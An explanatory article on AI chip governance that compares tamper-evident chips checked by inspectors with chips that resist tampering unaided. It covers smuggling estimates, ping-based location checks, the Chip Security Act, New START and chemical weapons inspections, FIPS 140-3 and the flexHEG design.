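# Tamper-evident AI chips with on-site inspection versus chips that resist tampering unaided

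## What tampering with an AI chip means and who would do it

A tamper-evident device shows lasting signs when someone physically interferes with it. A tamper-resistant device stops the interference, or makes it useless, even when nobody is watching. Engineers have built both for decades to guard bank keys, phone accounts and military codes. Researchers who study how governments might control artificial intelligence now ask which property is needed in AI chips, the specialised processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run large AI models.

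Governments are interested in AI chips because they are easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set, but very few factories can make an advanced chip. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China since October 2022, and several proposals for international agreements would limit or monitor large training runs. After a sale, though, the chip sits in a building owned by the party the rules bind. Some researchers therefore propose building part of the enforcement into the chip, which works only if the owner cannot alter the chip unnoticed. *Tampering* means physically altering or probing a chip, or the hardware around it, to defeat a security function or extract a secret.

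### What an attacker wants from the chip

Location reporting, operating licences and workload attestation come up repeatedly in the proposals. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes all three.

Location reporting lets a chip's owner prove that the chip has not moved to a forbidden country. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, because light could not travel farther and back in that time. Using several servers in different places narrows the area. A cheat who delays the reply only makes the chip look farther away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, cites an estimate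 that a software version of this with several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

An operating licence is a permit that a chip needs to run at full speed. A regulator or manufacturer signs the licence with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key, which can be used to check the signature but not to forge one. In some designs, each licence adds to an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip issues a new random number for every renewal so that an old licence can't be reused. Ansari describes a scheme from the research institute RAND in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its performance.

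Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity, software or activity. It could cover how much computation a training run used, or which data went into it, without showing an inspector the model. Some of the machinery exists in commercial chips. Nvidia fuses a key into the silicon of its H100 data-centre chip. At start-up, the chip checks that its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) carries a valid signature, and a separate processor verifies the attestation reports.

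An attacker's target depends on which of the chip's functions they want to defeat. For location and attestation, the target is the signing key. Someone who has copied the key can put an ordinary computer in the permitted country and have it answer for a chip on another continent. Checks that use the speed of light to infer distance from the reply time would not detect this, because the computer that replies is in the permitted country. The same key can also sign a report on a workload that never ran.

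An attacker can get a similar result by altering the firmware, without extracting the key. If the altered code counts only half of the chip's operations, the chip will put a genuine signature on a false number. The start-up check is meant to block such code, so the attacker has to defeat it, for instance by glitching, which means briefly disturbing the supply voltage at the moment the chip compares signatures.

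A licence lock is a different sort of target because the chip can check licences with a public key and need not hold any secret worth stealing. The attacker wants to make the check pass when it should fail, or to run the rest of the chip without it. A glitch may do that, as may a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that cuts and adds connections on a chip at microscopic scale. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) raises the worry that a lock in firmware gives a skilled attacker a single point of failure. It proposes thousands of small circuits that each check for authorisation independently, so someone who rewired one would still have to defeat the others.

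Attackers can also bypass a chip's protections without physically tampering with it. In a blog post about the early proposals, the security engineer Chris Rohlf pointed out that a software flaw present in every chip would make a bypass very cheap, since one exploit would work on all of them (Rohlf, 2024). Such an attack leaves no physical trace for an inspector to find and triggers no tamper sensor. A back door that someone inserts during design or manufacturing is worse, because it is there before anyone seals the chip. Ansari considers it a more serious threat from states than laboratory attacks on individual chips. Stronger hardware and regular inspections both depend on other measures to block these attacks.

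### Resistance, response and evidence

*Tamper resistance* is the ability of hardware to stop tampering, or make it useless, with no inspector present. A bank card is a familiar example. Its chip holds a key that the customers, shopkeepers and sometimes thieves who handle the card cannot readily read out. The bank never inspects the card because it relies on the key being more trouble to extract than one account is worth.

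*Tamper response* is a form of resistance in which the device detects an intrusion and wipes its keys or disables itself. Banks have long kept their master keys in what is essentially a computer in a steel case, with a switch under the lid. Opening the lid erases the memory, so an intruder can't take the keys. An AI chip in a housing with sensors could work the same way, and some designs also blow tiny fuses so that the chip never runs again.

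*Tamper evidence* means that tampering with hardware leaves lasting signs for someone to find later. Military couriers once carried paper code keys in containers that could not be opened and closed again without a trace. A spy could still read the keys, but the owner could see that the container had been opened and stop using them. A *seal* is any device meant to reveal entry rather than prevent it.

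In practice, tamper response and tamper evidence differ most in the minutes after an intrusion. A device with tamper response has already acted, while a device with tamper evidence keeps running as before. If the attacker has taken its key, no statement signed with that key can be trusted from then on, but nobody will find out until a person visits, compares the seal with a record of how it looked when intact, and reports the result. Tamper evidence therefore works only with a staff of inspectors who have a right of entry.

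The two properties can overlap. A chip that has wiped its own keys can no longer sign anything, and an exporter thousands of kilometres away will notice that the signatures have stopped. But they also stop if the chip burns out or its owner unplugs it. The exporter can't tell these cases apart remotely, but an on-site inspection would show the cause.

The word "tamper-proof" is also common in this literature, and it can mislead because it suggests that a device is either secure or not. Hardware security is a matter of degree, and a bank card that withstands a pickpocket may not withstand a university laboratory. Ansari objects to the word for this reason and asks instead which attacker the device has to withstand.

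### The smuggler and the treaty party

One party that might tamper with a chip is a smuggler, who has obtained chips in breach of an export rule and expects no inspection. Smugglers can work on a chip in private for as long as they like, with any tool, and have no reason to hide the damage. They can grind off the packaging, ruin twenty chips to learn where the sensors are, and throw the remains away. They succeed if the twenty-first chip still computes. A tamper-evident seal is useless against them because no inspector will ever see it, so the exporter can rely only on the chip's resistance to tampering.

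An attacker can benefit from tampering with a chip even if the chip is wrecked in the process. The attacker learns a method, and if all the chips share a secret, can get that secret from a single wrecked chip. Designers therefore want a separate key in each chip.

A treaty party is a state, or a company under a state's protection, that has accepted limits on its AI chips and lets inspectors in to check. It probably has better laboratories than the smuggler, and it may legally hold tens of thousands of chips. But to cheat, it has to open the housing, take the key or disable the lock, keep the chip working, close the housing and restore its appearance in every detail the inspectors examine. It has to do this on enough chips to make the cheating worthwhile, and finish before the next visit, whose date it may not know. Inspectors can catch it by finding signs of tampering on a single chip.

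*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two kinds of attacker. An open adversary does not care about discovery, so it can try repeatedly and by any method. A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects not to be caught, so being detected once can end the attempt. The essay argues that verification under an agreement therefore does not need perfect security everywhere. Whether the risk of discovery restrains a real state depends on the consequences it would face, which are as much a matter of politics as of hardware.

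The contrast between a treaty party and a smuggler is not absolute. A treaty party could practice tampering in private on chips that the inspectors do not count, such as smuggled ones or ones it has reported as broken. It could also stop caring about discovery, expel the inspectors and use its chips without restriction, which is called *breakout*. After that, seals are as useless against the state as they are against a smuggler. Conversely, a trading company that diverts some of its chips and keeps the rest may have to face an official's inspection, and to that extent it has to behave like a covert adversary.

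Ansari sorts attackers by capability rather than motive. Commercial firms that want to avoid licence costs will mostly attack software and badly enforced start-up checks. Well-funded groups outside government can also glitch a chip's voltage and recover a key by measuring power consumption, using equipment that anyone can buy. States have failure-analysis laboratories, where specialists strip a chip's packaging, put probes on its internal wires and edit its circuits.

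Rohlf and Ansari disagree about how worrying that last group is. Rohlf thinks physical attacks are usually not insurmountable for a state that can acquire many of the devices. Ansari answers, in effect, that such attacks do not scale, because editing or probing thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for a very capable actor, but gives no cost figure. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because both are concerned with the cost of attacking more chips after the first. Rohlf wants that cost to grow at least in proportion to the number of chips, as it would if each one held a unique key that took custom equipment to extract. If it does, Ansari is right. But if the first few wrecked chips reveal a shortcut, such as a blind spot in the sensors that a simple jig can hit every time, attacking the next thousand becomes far cheaper, and the defence fails against a smuggler.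 A treaty party would need a shortcut that also leaves no mark, and the case for tamper evidence rests on how much harder that is to find.

### An early statement of the trade

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, raises the idea that inspections might substitute for some of the hardware's resistance to tampering. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote it in collaboration with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, mainly for American officials who were finding export controls hard to enforce. They noted that chip smuggling was already happening.

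They first observe that leading chips already have many of the necessary features. Apple uses such features to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone, and Google uses them to check remotely that chips in its data centres are sound. But firms did not build these commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Nvidia's protections on the H100, for example, "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", according to a RAND report that Ansari quotes. Those protections are meant to keep the customers of a cloud service apart from one another.

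According to the CNAS report, how much hardening a chip needs depends on whether it will be used in a minimally, covertly or openly adversarial context. Of the actors described above, a cloud company that reports to its own government and has little to gain from cheating would belong in the minimally adversarial context, a treaty party with something to hide in the covert one, and the smuggler in the open one.

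The CNAS report proposes strengthening chip security in stages. In the short term, a firmware update could add an early form of operating licence to chips that exporters were already going to sell to places with a high risk of diversion. CNAS presents this as an additional precaution, and it would not withstand a determined physical attack. The next step, which the report calls promising and relatively feasible, is to make devices tamper-evident, so that interference leaves indelible traces. This "could be a sufficient level of security" where occasional physical inspections are possible. Later generations of chips would have stronger protection, progressing towards full tamper-proofing, which would "make physical inspections less necessary".

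The word "occasional" matters a good deal, since it could describe inspections every week or every three years, of every chip or of ten. The report also says, rightly, that someone would have to track who owns the chips, because an inspector without a list cannot notice a missing chip. To learn which protections can be trusted in which settings, it recommends a public prize for breaking the security features of existing chips, and export licences whose terms depend on the features on the device.

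CNAS estimated that leading firms could provide adequate hardware security with 18 months to 4 years of involved technical effort. The range covers both tamper evidence and tamper-proofing, though the sequence implies that tamper evidence would come sooner. It starts when firms commit to the work, not when the estimate was published. According to Ansari, the same report adds 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

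These estimates of what was possible date from January 2024. In April 2026, Ansari said that attestation able to withstand a state with physical access to the chip still needed research and development, but that the gap between it and commercial versions was narrowing.

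## What physical access exporters and treaty inspectors can get

Tamper evidence depends on inspectors being able to reach the chips. Exporters have some access, since American officials and Nvidia visit some buyers. Treaty inspectors don't always get access, because states have shut them out or never sent them.

### How often export officials see a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, can look at goods after export through end-use checks. An official, often an export control officer posted to an embassy, visits the buyer and confirms that the goods are there and that the buyer uses them as promised. In the early 2020s BIS reported between one and two thousand checks a year worldwide, across all controlled products, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

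Only one officer covers all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era of "trusted trade" with US partners*. In November 2026, BIS extended its licence requirements for AI chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion, and four of them (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand) were in that region, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

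BIS officers can enter a building abroad only if the buyer lets them in, and some governments insist on arranging the visit themselves. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government holds up a check for 60 days, the bureau starts adding the buyer to a list of unverified companies. After another 60 days, it starts moving the buyer to the Entity List, which cuts companies off from most controlled American goods. That is a real threat to a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but not to a shell company that has already resold its only shipment.

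Estimates of the number of smuggled chips far exceed what this system could check chip by chip. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 combined, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* relays an earlier estimate of about 140,000 for 2024 alone, or roughly 10% of China's capacity for training AI models, with a high-end figure of 40%. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites the research group Epoch AI's calculation that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it.

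These are statistical models based on the cases that people happened to find. In an interview with Tavenner, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compares smuggling to an iceberg. Nobody knows how much of it is hidden. If half is, the true total is twice what investigators have found, and if 90% is, the total is ten times as large.

An Nvidia spokesperson, by contrast, called smuggling a "nonfactor" and put the diversion found in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. But court cases can only give a minimum for the total. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since conceded under oath that some of the company's chips reached China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock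 in export controls*.

Dividing the number of chips by the number of checks would exaggerate the problem, since one visit to a data centre can cover thousands of chips. The greater difficulty is that an officer goes to the address in the paperwork, and the chips may not be there. Feldgoise points out that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. An officer who finds an empty room at least learns that something is wrong, but *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, describes buyers who pass audits with non-working replica servers while the real chips run elsewhere. An inspector who only counts boxes would miss this, but could catch it by making each chip sign a random number, provided the keys were still secret.

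Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) discusses an August 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert. These trackers follow the crate, so they don't help once someone has unpacked the chips. Nvidia is making its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS checks. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Chip-Exporte*. Nvidia says it will also keep checking in person, after delivery, that chips have stayed at the approved site.

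Exporters or treaty inspectors can get physical access to chips whose buyer is known and wants to keep buying, but not to smuggled chips.

### Locating a chip from a distance

CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares ways of locating exported chips. They considered in-person visits, having owners mail in chips for inspection, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of electronic geolocation. Only two methods met their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. These were physical inspection and ping-based location verification, which is CSET's name for the timed exchange of signals described in the previous section.

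The rejected methods are mostly too easy to fool. According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a cheat can fake GPS signals, which often don't get through the walls of a data centre anyway. Internet addresses are also unreliable. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips behind addresses that appeared to be in China, but warned that a proxy could have routed the traffic through China from somewhere else.

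A ping check could use a trusted server in Singapore to test a chip that the buyer says is in Malaysia, a few dozen kilometres away. China's southern island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so no signal can make the round trip in less than about 13 milliseconds. If the chip replies in 5 milliseconds, it isn't on Hainan or anywhere farther away. This rough position is enough because the exporter needs to know little more than which country the chip is in.

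A quick reply proves that the chip is close, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, since a roundabout cable or a congested network also delays replies. No reply at all is even harder to interpret. The chip may be in a warehouse because the building meant for it has no power yet, or it may have burned out. Its owner may have switched it off to save electricity, or put it on a network with no outside connection, as a bank or a defence ministry might. It may also have been smuggled to Shenzhen or opened in a laboratory for tampering.

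Suppose an exporter monitors 100,000 chips. Smugglers have taken 500 of them, all of which have gone silent, and another 2,000 are silent at any given time for innocent reasons. Only one in five silent chips has then been smuggled, and the exporter can't tell which ones without more information. Requiring owners to report storage and breakdowns in advance would shrink the innocent group, but smugglers can file such reports too, so someone still has to check the warehouse in person.

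Even a prompt reply may come from an impostor with a copied key. To guard against that, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware rather than by a key. Their prototype identified the right chip up to 100% of the time in small-scale tests. This is encouraging but weak evidence for a system that would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips while someone tried to imitate them.

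CSET also compared costs. In its simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases, and says that pings have serious limitations. The result is strong evidence that an exporter with a fixed budget should start with pings. It is less informative about tampering, because a chip at its declared address with a disabled licence lock will still answer every ping on time, and only an examination of the hardware could reveal the tampering.

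### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require some form of location checking. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to secure their most advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" and to report diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the definition in the committee's text of the bill, under which a mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The Commerce Department would choose among about four options, one of which is ping checks. If it chose audits, an exporter might comply by sending an auditor from time to time, without changing the chip. News reports tend to describe the bill more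 narrowly, as a tracking mandate. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, for instance, says it would require chipmakers to track the location of their processors.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, has two complaints. One is about the word "periodic", which allows surprise visits but doesn't require them. A company that knows the date can move incriminating equipment out before the auditor arrives, or borrow equipment to replace what is missing. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits alongside scheduled ones for this reason. The complaint is sound, though Commerce could address it in regulations without any change to the bill.

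The other concerns delay. The May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to require the first mechanisms, and the committee's version gives it a year. Commerce would also have to assess stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment, instead of one. It would then have up to two more years in which it "may" require them, where the earlier text said "shall". If every step took as long as the bill allows, stronger mechanisms would arrive about four years after enactment. Rehman assumes that the longer deadlines came from industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, but offers no evidence.

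The text would also require exporters to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They would have to report any evidence of tampering or attempted tampering too. This puts the burden of explaining a missing confirmation on the exporter and its customer. BIS would receive a good many reports about broken chips and unfinished buildings, and would need people to follow them up.

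The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, has told critics worried about surveillance that companies would hold the location data and do the verifying, and would notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That answers the privacy worry fairly well. But a supplier that found a broken seal at a large customer's site would have to report a customer it wants to keep, a conflict of interest that treaty inspectors don't have. The supplier's right to enter the site also comes from a sales contract.

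Commercial objections to the bill are about trust. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece, argues that Chinese companies would sell their own chips as tracking-free. It also argues that buyers in friendly countries would worry most about a clause that raises the possibility of "workload verification", meaning checks on what a chip is computing. The concern about workloads is stronger than the one about location, since a timed signal tells the exporter almost nothing about a customer's business. An audit is more intrusive than a timed signal because it brings an outsider into the server room.

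As of 3 December 2026 the bill was not yet law. Senators had used a manager's amendment, a package of changes, to add a version of it to their annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, who lead the two parties in the House, had both supported adding chip restrictions to the final text, and that lawmakers were circulating revised wording. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support that same day. The White House had discussed the measures with lawmakers without endorsing them, The Korea Times reported in November in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Brendan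 Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the measures, told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). The clause on audits could still change before a final vote.

### What treaties have granted

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Ten could be at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight at sites that held only non-deployed equipment. The visiting side had to give at least 32 hours' notice, but it named the base only after its team had landed. From then on, the host could not move the weapons subject to inspection off the site.

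Eighteen visits were enough to be useful because the inspectors already knew what they should find. The two governments exchanged a full database twice a year, every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifier, and each side notified the other when weapons moved. The treaty limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. At a missile base, the inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads, which the host could cover to keep their design secret. A comparable arrangement for AI chips would need a register of serial numbers and sites before inspections began. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also recommends a central chip register for export enforcement. The committee text of the Chip Security Act allows Commerce to keep such a record but does not require it.

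Inspections under New START stopped almost six years before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Both sides suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, after 328 visits in total. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. If inspections stopped in the same way under an agreement that relied on seals on AI chips, the seals would still record tampering, but inspectors could not check them.

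The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives a broader right on paper. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The organisation that runs the convention sends inspectors unless its 41-member Executive Council votes within 12 hours, by a three-quarters majority, to stop the inspection, so the accused state's allies can't easily block it. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands.

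Reaching the building takes longer, because the host can dispute the boundary of the area that inspectors may enter and has up to 108 hours after their arrival to let them inside. During that time, the host must record the vehicles leaving the site, and the inspectors may watch the exits. A state would therefore find it hard to drive tampered chips away from a data centre. It could still smash them, but if the inspectors had a register of the chips, they would notice that some were missing.

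Once inside, the team works under "managed access", which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention allows the host to shroud computers and log off computer systems, for example. These measures are a minor nuisance in a chemical weapons inspection, but AI chip inspectors would come to examine the computers themselves, so negotiators could not simply copy the clause. They would have to specify which surfaces, serial numbers and test responses an inspector may always see.

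By 2025 no state had requested a challenge inspection. Governments may have feared revealing their intelligence sources, embarrassing themselves by finding nothing, or provoking a retaliatory request. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but without any requests there is no evidence either way. New START's modest quota of visits produced far more access, because requesting a visit did not imply an accusation.

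### Entry, notice, frequency and knowledge compared

| | US end-use check | Audit under the Chip Security Act (March 2026 text) | New START inspection | Chemical weapons challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | None. The buyer, and sometimes its government, must agree, but refusal can cost the buyer its supply | Not a treaty right; depends on the buyer's agreement | Treaty right, at declared sites | Treaty right, anywhere in a member state, with managed access |
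| Notice | By arrangement | Not specified | At least 32 hours, with the site named after arrival | At least 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours before entry |
| Frequency | One to two thousand a year in the early 2020s, for all goods worldwide | "Periodic", at an interval left open | Up to 18 a year for each side; none after March 2020 | No quota; none requested by 2025 |
| Knowledge of where the items are | Licence applications and sales records | Approved destination; central record optional | Database exchanged twice a year, with unique identifiers | Declared sites, plus whatever the accusing state has learned |

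Of the table's four rows, visit frequency matters least for choosing hardware. Even a rare visit can expose tampering if the inspector knows which chips should be there and the owner can't prepare for it, but weekly visits don't help if the inspector goes to the wrong address. Nuclear safeguards inspectors, who return to the same declared plants year after year, also rely on knowing what should be there.

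An exporter can get some of the access that a treaty would give by attaching conditions to its export licences. Large shipments to Malaysia or Singapore now need a licence, so Commerce could require short-notice visits, and a data centre that depends on American chips would have reason to agree. Tamper-evident hardware could then be useful without a treaty. Access to chips sold legally to China would be harder to get. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia has since halted shipments of the H200, the chip that the policy was designed to allow. Those chips would have had known owners and addresses, but American officials would have needed Beijing's agreement to inspect them, and the laboratories best able to attack them would have been in the same country. An exporter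 that could not count on inspections would want chips that resist tampering unaided as well as chips that show it.

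## Building a chip that resists tampering without inspectors

An exporter who can't count on inspections needs a device that senses an intruder and destroys whatever they are after before the intruder can reach it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) surveys ways to do this for AI chips. Onni Aarne also co-wrote the CNAS report, and James Petrie proposed the thousands of small licence-checking circuits described earlier.

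The protection a chip needs depends on what its owner has promised. If the promise concerns past use, such as how much computation went into a training run, an enclosure that shows tampering is enough, provided someone inspects it. If the promise concerns future use, the enclosure has to disable the chip before anyone can remove its controls, because leaving evidence won't deter a smuggler or an owner who has decided to abandon the agreement.

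### Sensing, power, wiping and disabling

The usual boundary is a housing with an electrical conductor running through its walls. In one version, a single track winds back and forth over the surface and a circuit measures its capacitance, meaning how much charge it holds. In another, the circuit measures the resistance of a mesh. A drill that cuts or shifts the conductor changes the reading. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an "anti-tamper radio", which fills the enclosure with radio waves and records how they reflect, so a foreign object anywhere inside alters the pattern. This covers the whole volume as well as the walls, but the tests Petrie and Aarne cite used only metal probes.

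Some attackers will try to disrupt the electronics without breaching the wall around them. Designers therefore add sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances, temperature and sudden temperature changes. If one sensor controls the response, an attacker needs to defeat only that one, so Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response independently.

Sensors need power, and a chip may spend weeks in shipping or storage without any. A battery inside or outside the enclosure can keep the sensors running. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest powering the chips throughout shipment, much as hauliers keep some goods refrigerated. If the device treats a flat battery as an attack, it will eventually destroy itself even if nobody has tampered with it, but if it doesn't, an attacker can wait until the battery runs out and the sensors stop.

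One way to avoid this is a *physically unclonable function*, a circuit that calculates a secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in a piece of hardware. If that hardware is the mesh in the enclosure wall, cutting the mesh changes the variations, and the device can no longer calculate its key. This protects the key even when the power is off. After the device calculates the key at startup, the same circuit can switch to detecting intrusions.

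Petrie and Aarne see several limits. Calculating the key may take seconds, while some attacks must be stopped within milliseconds, so the device still needs active sensing while it runs. The key also passes through wires and temporary storage whenever the chip uses it, and a probe might read it there. Losing the key stops a chip from computing only if the key unlocks something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. An attacker could then look for an unlocked copy of the firmware, and a copy leaked by one employee of the manufacturer might work on every chip.

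When a device with active sensors detects an intrusion, it wipes its keys and any confidential data. Petrie and Aarne add that other people have to learn of the tampering, or they may go on trusting a compromised chip. They suggest having each chip regularly send an "all OK" signal and investigating when the signal stops. An exporter who did this would face the problem of silent chips described in the previous section.

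A wiped chip may still be able to compute, since multiplying matrices requires no secret. To prevent that, the device has to damage itself. Petrie and Aarne give three options:

- Capacitors inside the enclosure store charge during normal operation and release it into the chip as an excessive voltage. This needs no change to the main chip, so engineers could add it to existing designs.
- Antifuses are tiny links that start out disconnected and join permanently when a high voltage passes through them. A chip could contain thousands or millions of them and fail to work if their pattern changed. Designers would have to build them in from the beginning.
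- Nanothermite, a reactive coating on the chip's surface, burns when a small electrical pulse ignites it. Petrie and Aarne call this approach more experimental.

O'Gara and colleagues mention a gentler method than burning the chip, deleting the calibration values it needs to communicate with other components. An owner might be able to reverse this by measuring the values again, whereas a burnt chip is hard to restore.

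### What FIPS 140-3 and IBM's cards show

The US federal standard for devices that guard cryptographic keys is FIPS 140-3, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). A cryptographic module is hardware or software that stores keys and uses them to encrypt or sign data. Independent laboratories test each module against one of four levels. The *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019) from atsec, one of those laboratories, summarizes the physical requirements.

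| Level | Protection against opening or probing the module | Protection against attacks from outside, such as measuring power use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | Documented |
| 2 | Tamper evidence and an opaque covering | Documented |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, protection from direct probing, and a response when someone opens a cover or door; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, or testing for their effects | Tested |
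| 4 | An envelope that detects intrusion and responds to it; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, and against deliberately induced faults | Tested |

Level 2 depends on someone looking at the module. At Level 3, the module reacts when a cover or door is opened, but its walls mainly have to be strong. Level 4 extends the sensing to an envelope around the module, so it is the closest of the four levels to what an exporter would want.

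NIST designed its requirements, even those for Level 4, to help protect sensitive but unclassified information, and it gives hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of attackers. It warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". Its goal of making an attack cost more than the attacker could gain is useful for any security system.

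IBM makes some of the few devices with a Level 4 rating. Its cryptographic coprocessors are cards inside mainframe computers that handle tasks such as checking bank customers' PINs. According to IBM's *A Synopsis of z Systems Crypto Hardware*, the hardware wipes its keys when it detects attacks such as those using probes, radiation, temperature or manipulation of the power supply. IBM's data sheet for a recent card, the 4770, states that tampering permanently disables the card and that this protection is active from the time of manufacture.

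Active protection makes the card delicate to transport. IBM ships the 4770 in a thermally insulated box with gel packs, and requires a temperature between −34°C and 60°C and air pressure no lower than that at an altitude of about 5,000 metres. Conditions outside those limits may trigger the tamper sensors and destroy the card. A bank can manage this for a few cards, but an exporter of AI chips would have to manage it for hundreds of thousands, some of them passing through several distributors.

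NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) rates the 4770 at Level 4 overall under the older FIPS 140-2. The certificate ran until 21 September 2026, after which NIST moves all certificates under that standard to a historical list. An earlier IBM card, the 4769, is on that list because its certificate expired, according to NIST's *Certificate #4079*, so a card can lose its current status without anyone having found a flaw in it.

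In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the top rating, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM coprocessor. That record is reassuring about ordinary criminals but weak evidence about states, because a state laboratory that broke one would have good reason to keep it secret. Banks also keep these devices in guarded buildings, so few attackers have had a large supply of them and years to practise. The makers publish little about the defences, which slows attackers but also prevents outsiders from judging how strong the devices are.

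Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably compromise the best current enclosures, which is a significant concession because they argue for using such enclosures. They also say it is difficult to estimate what each additional device would cost to break.

Firms did not design the security features on existing AI chips to stop a well-equipped physical attacker. In 2025, academic researchers used physical access to break hardware in commercial use for confidential computing. This technology protects data while a processor works on it, both from other software on the machine and from the machine's operator.

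AI developers want stronger hardware mainly to stop thieves from copying their models. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting valuable models, calls for chips that keep a model safe even when someone physically attacks the hardware. But it also calls for guarded buildings with double-door entrances and shielded racks. A developer can rely on these measures because it controls the building, whereas an exporter has to assume that whoever controls the building wants the protections to fail.

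### A second processor inside the enclosure

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a design called flexHEG, which puts each AI chip in a protective enclosure with its memory and a small, separate *guarantee processor*. The British research agency ARIA commissioned their report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can read the data and instructions passing in either direction and sign attestations about the chip's work. A government, a group of governments or the chip's owner could also give it rules to enforce. It might prevent a very large training run from starting without a licence, or block the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update every three months. The updates would let the designers fix software flaws after sale, but not flaws in the enclosure.

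Some parts of the design are meant to reassure the chip's owner. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper-detection circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the self-destruction remotely. They want the design published, so that a Chinese or American laboratory could compare it with randomly chosen chips and look for back doors. Petrie and Aarne also raise the possibility of using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and having them vote on each decision.

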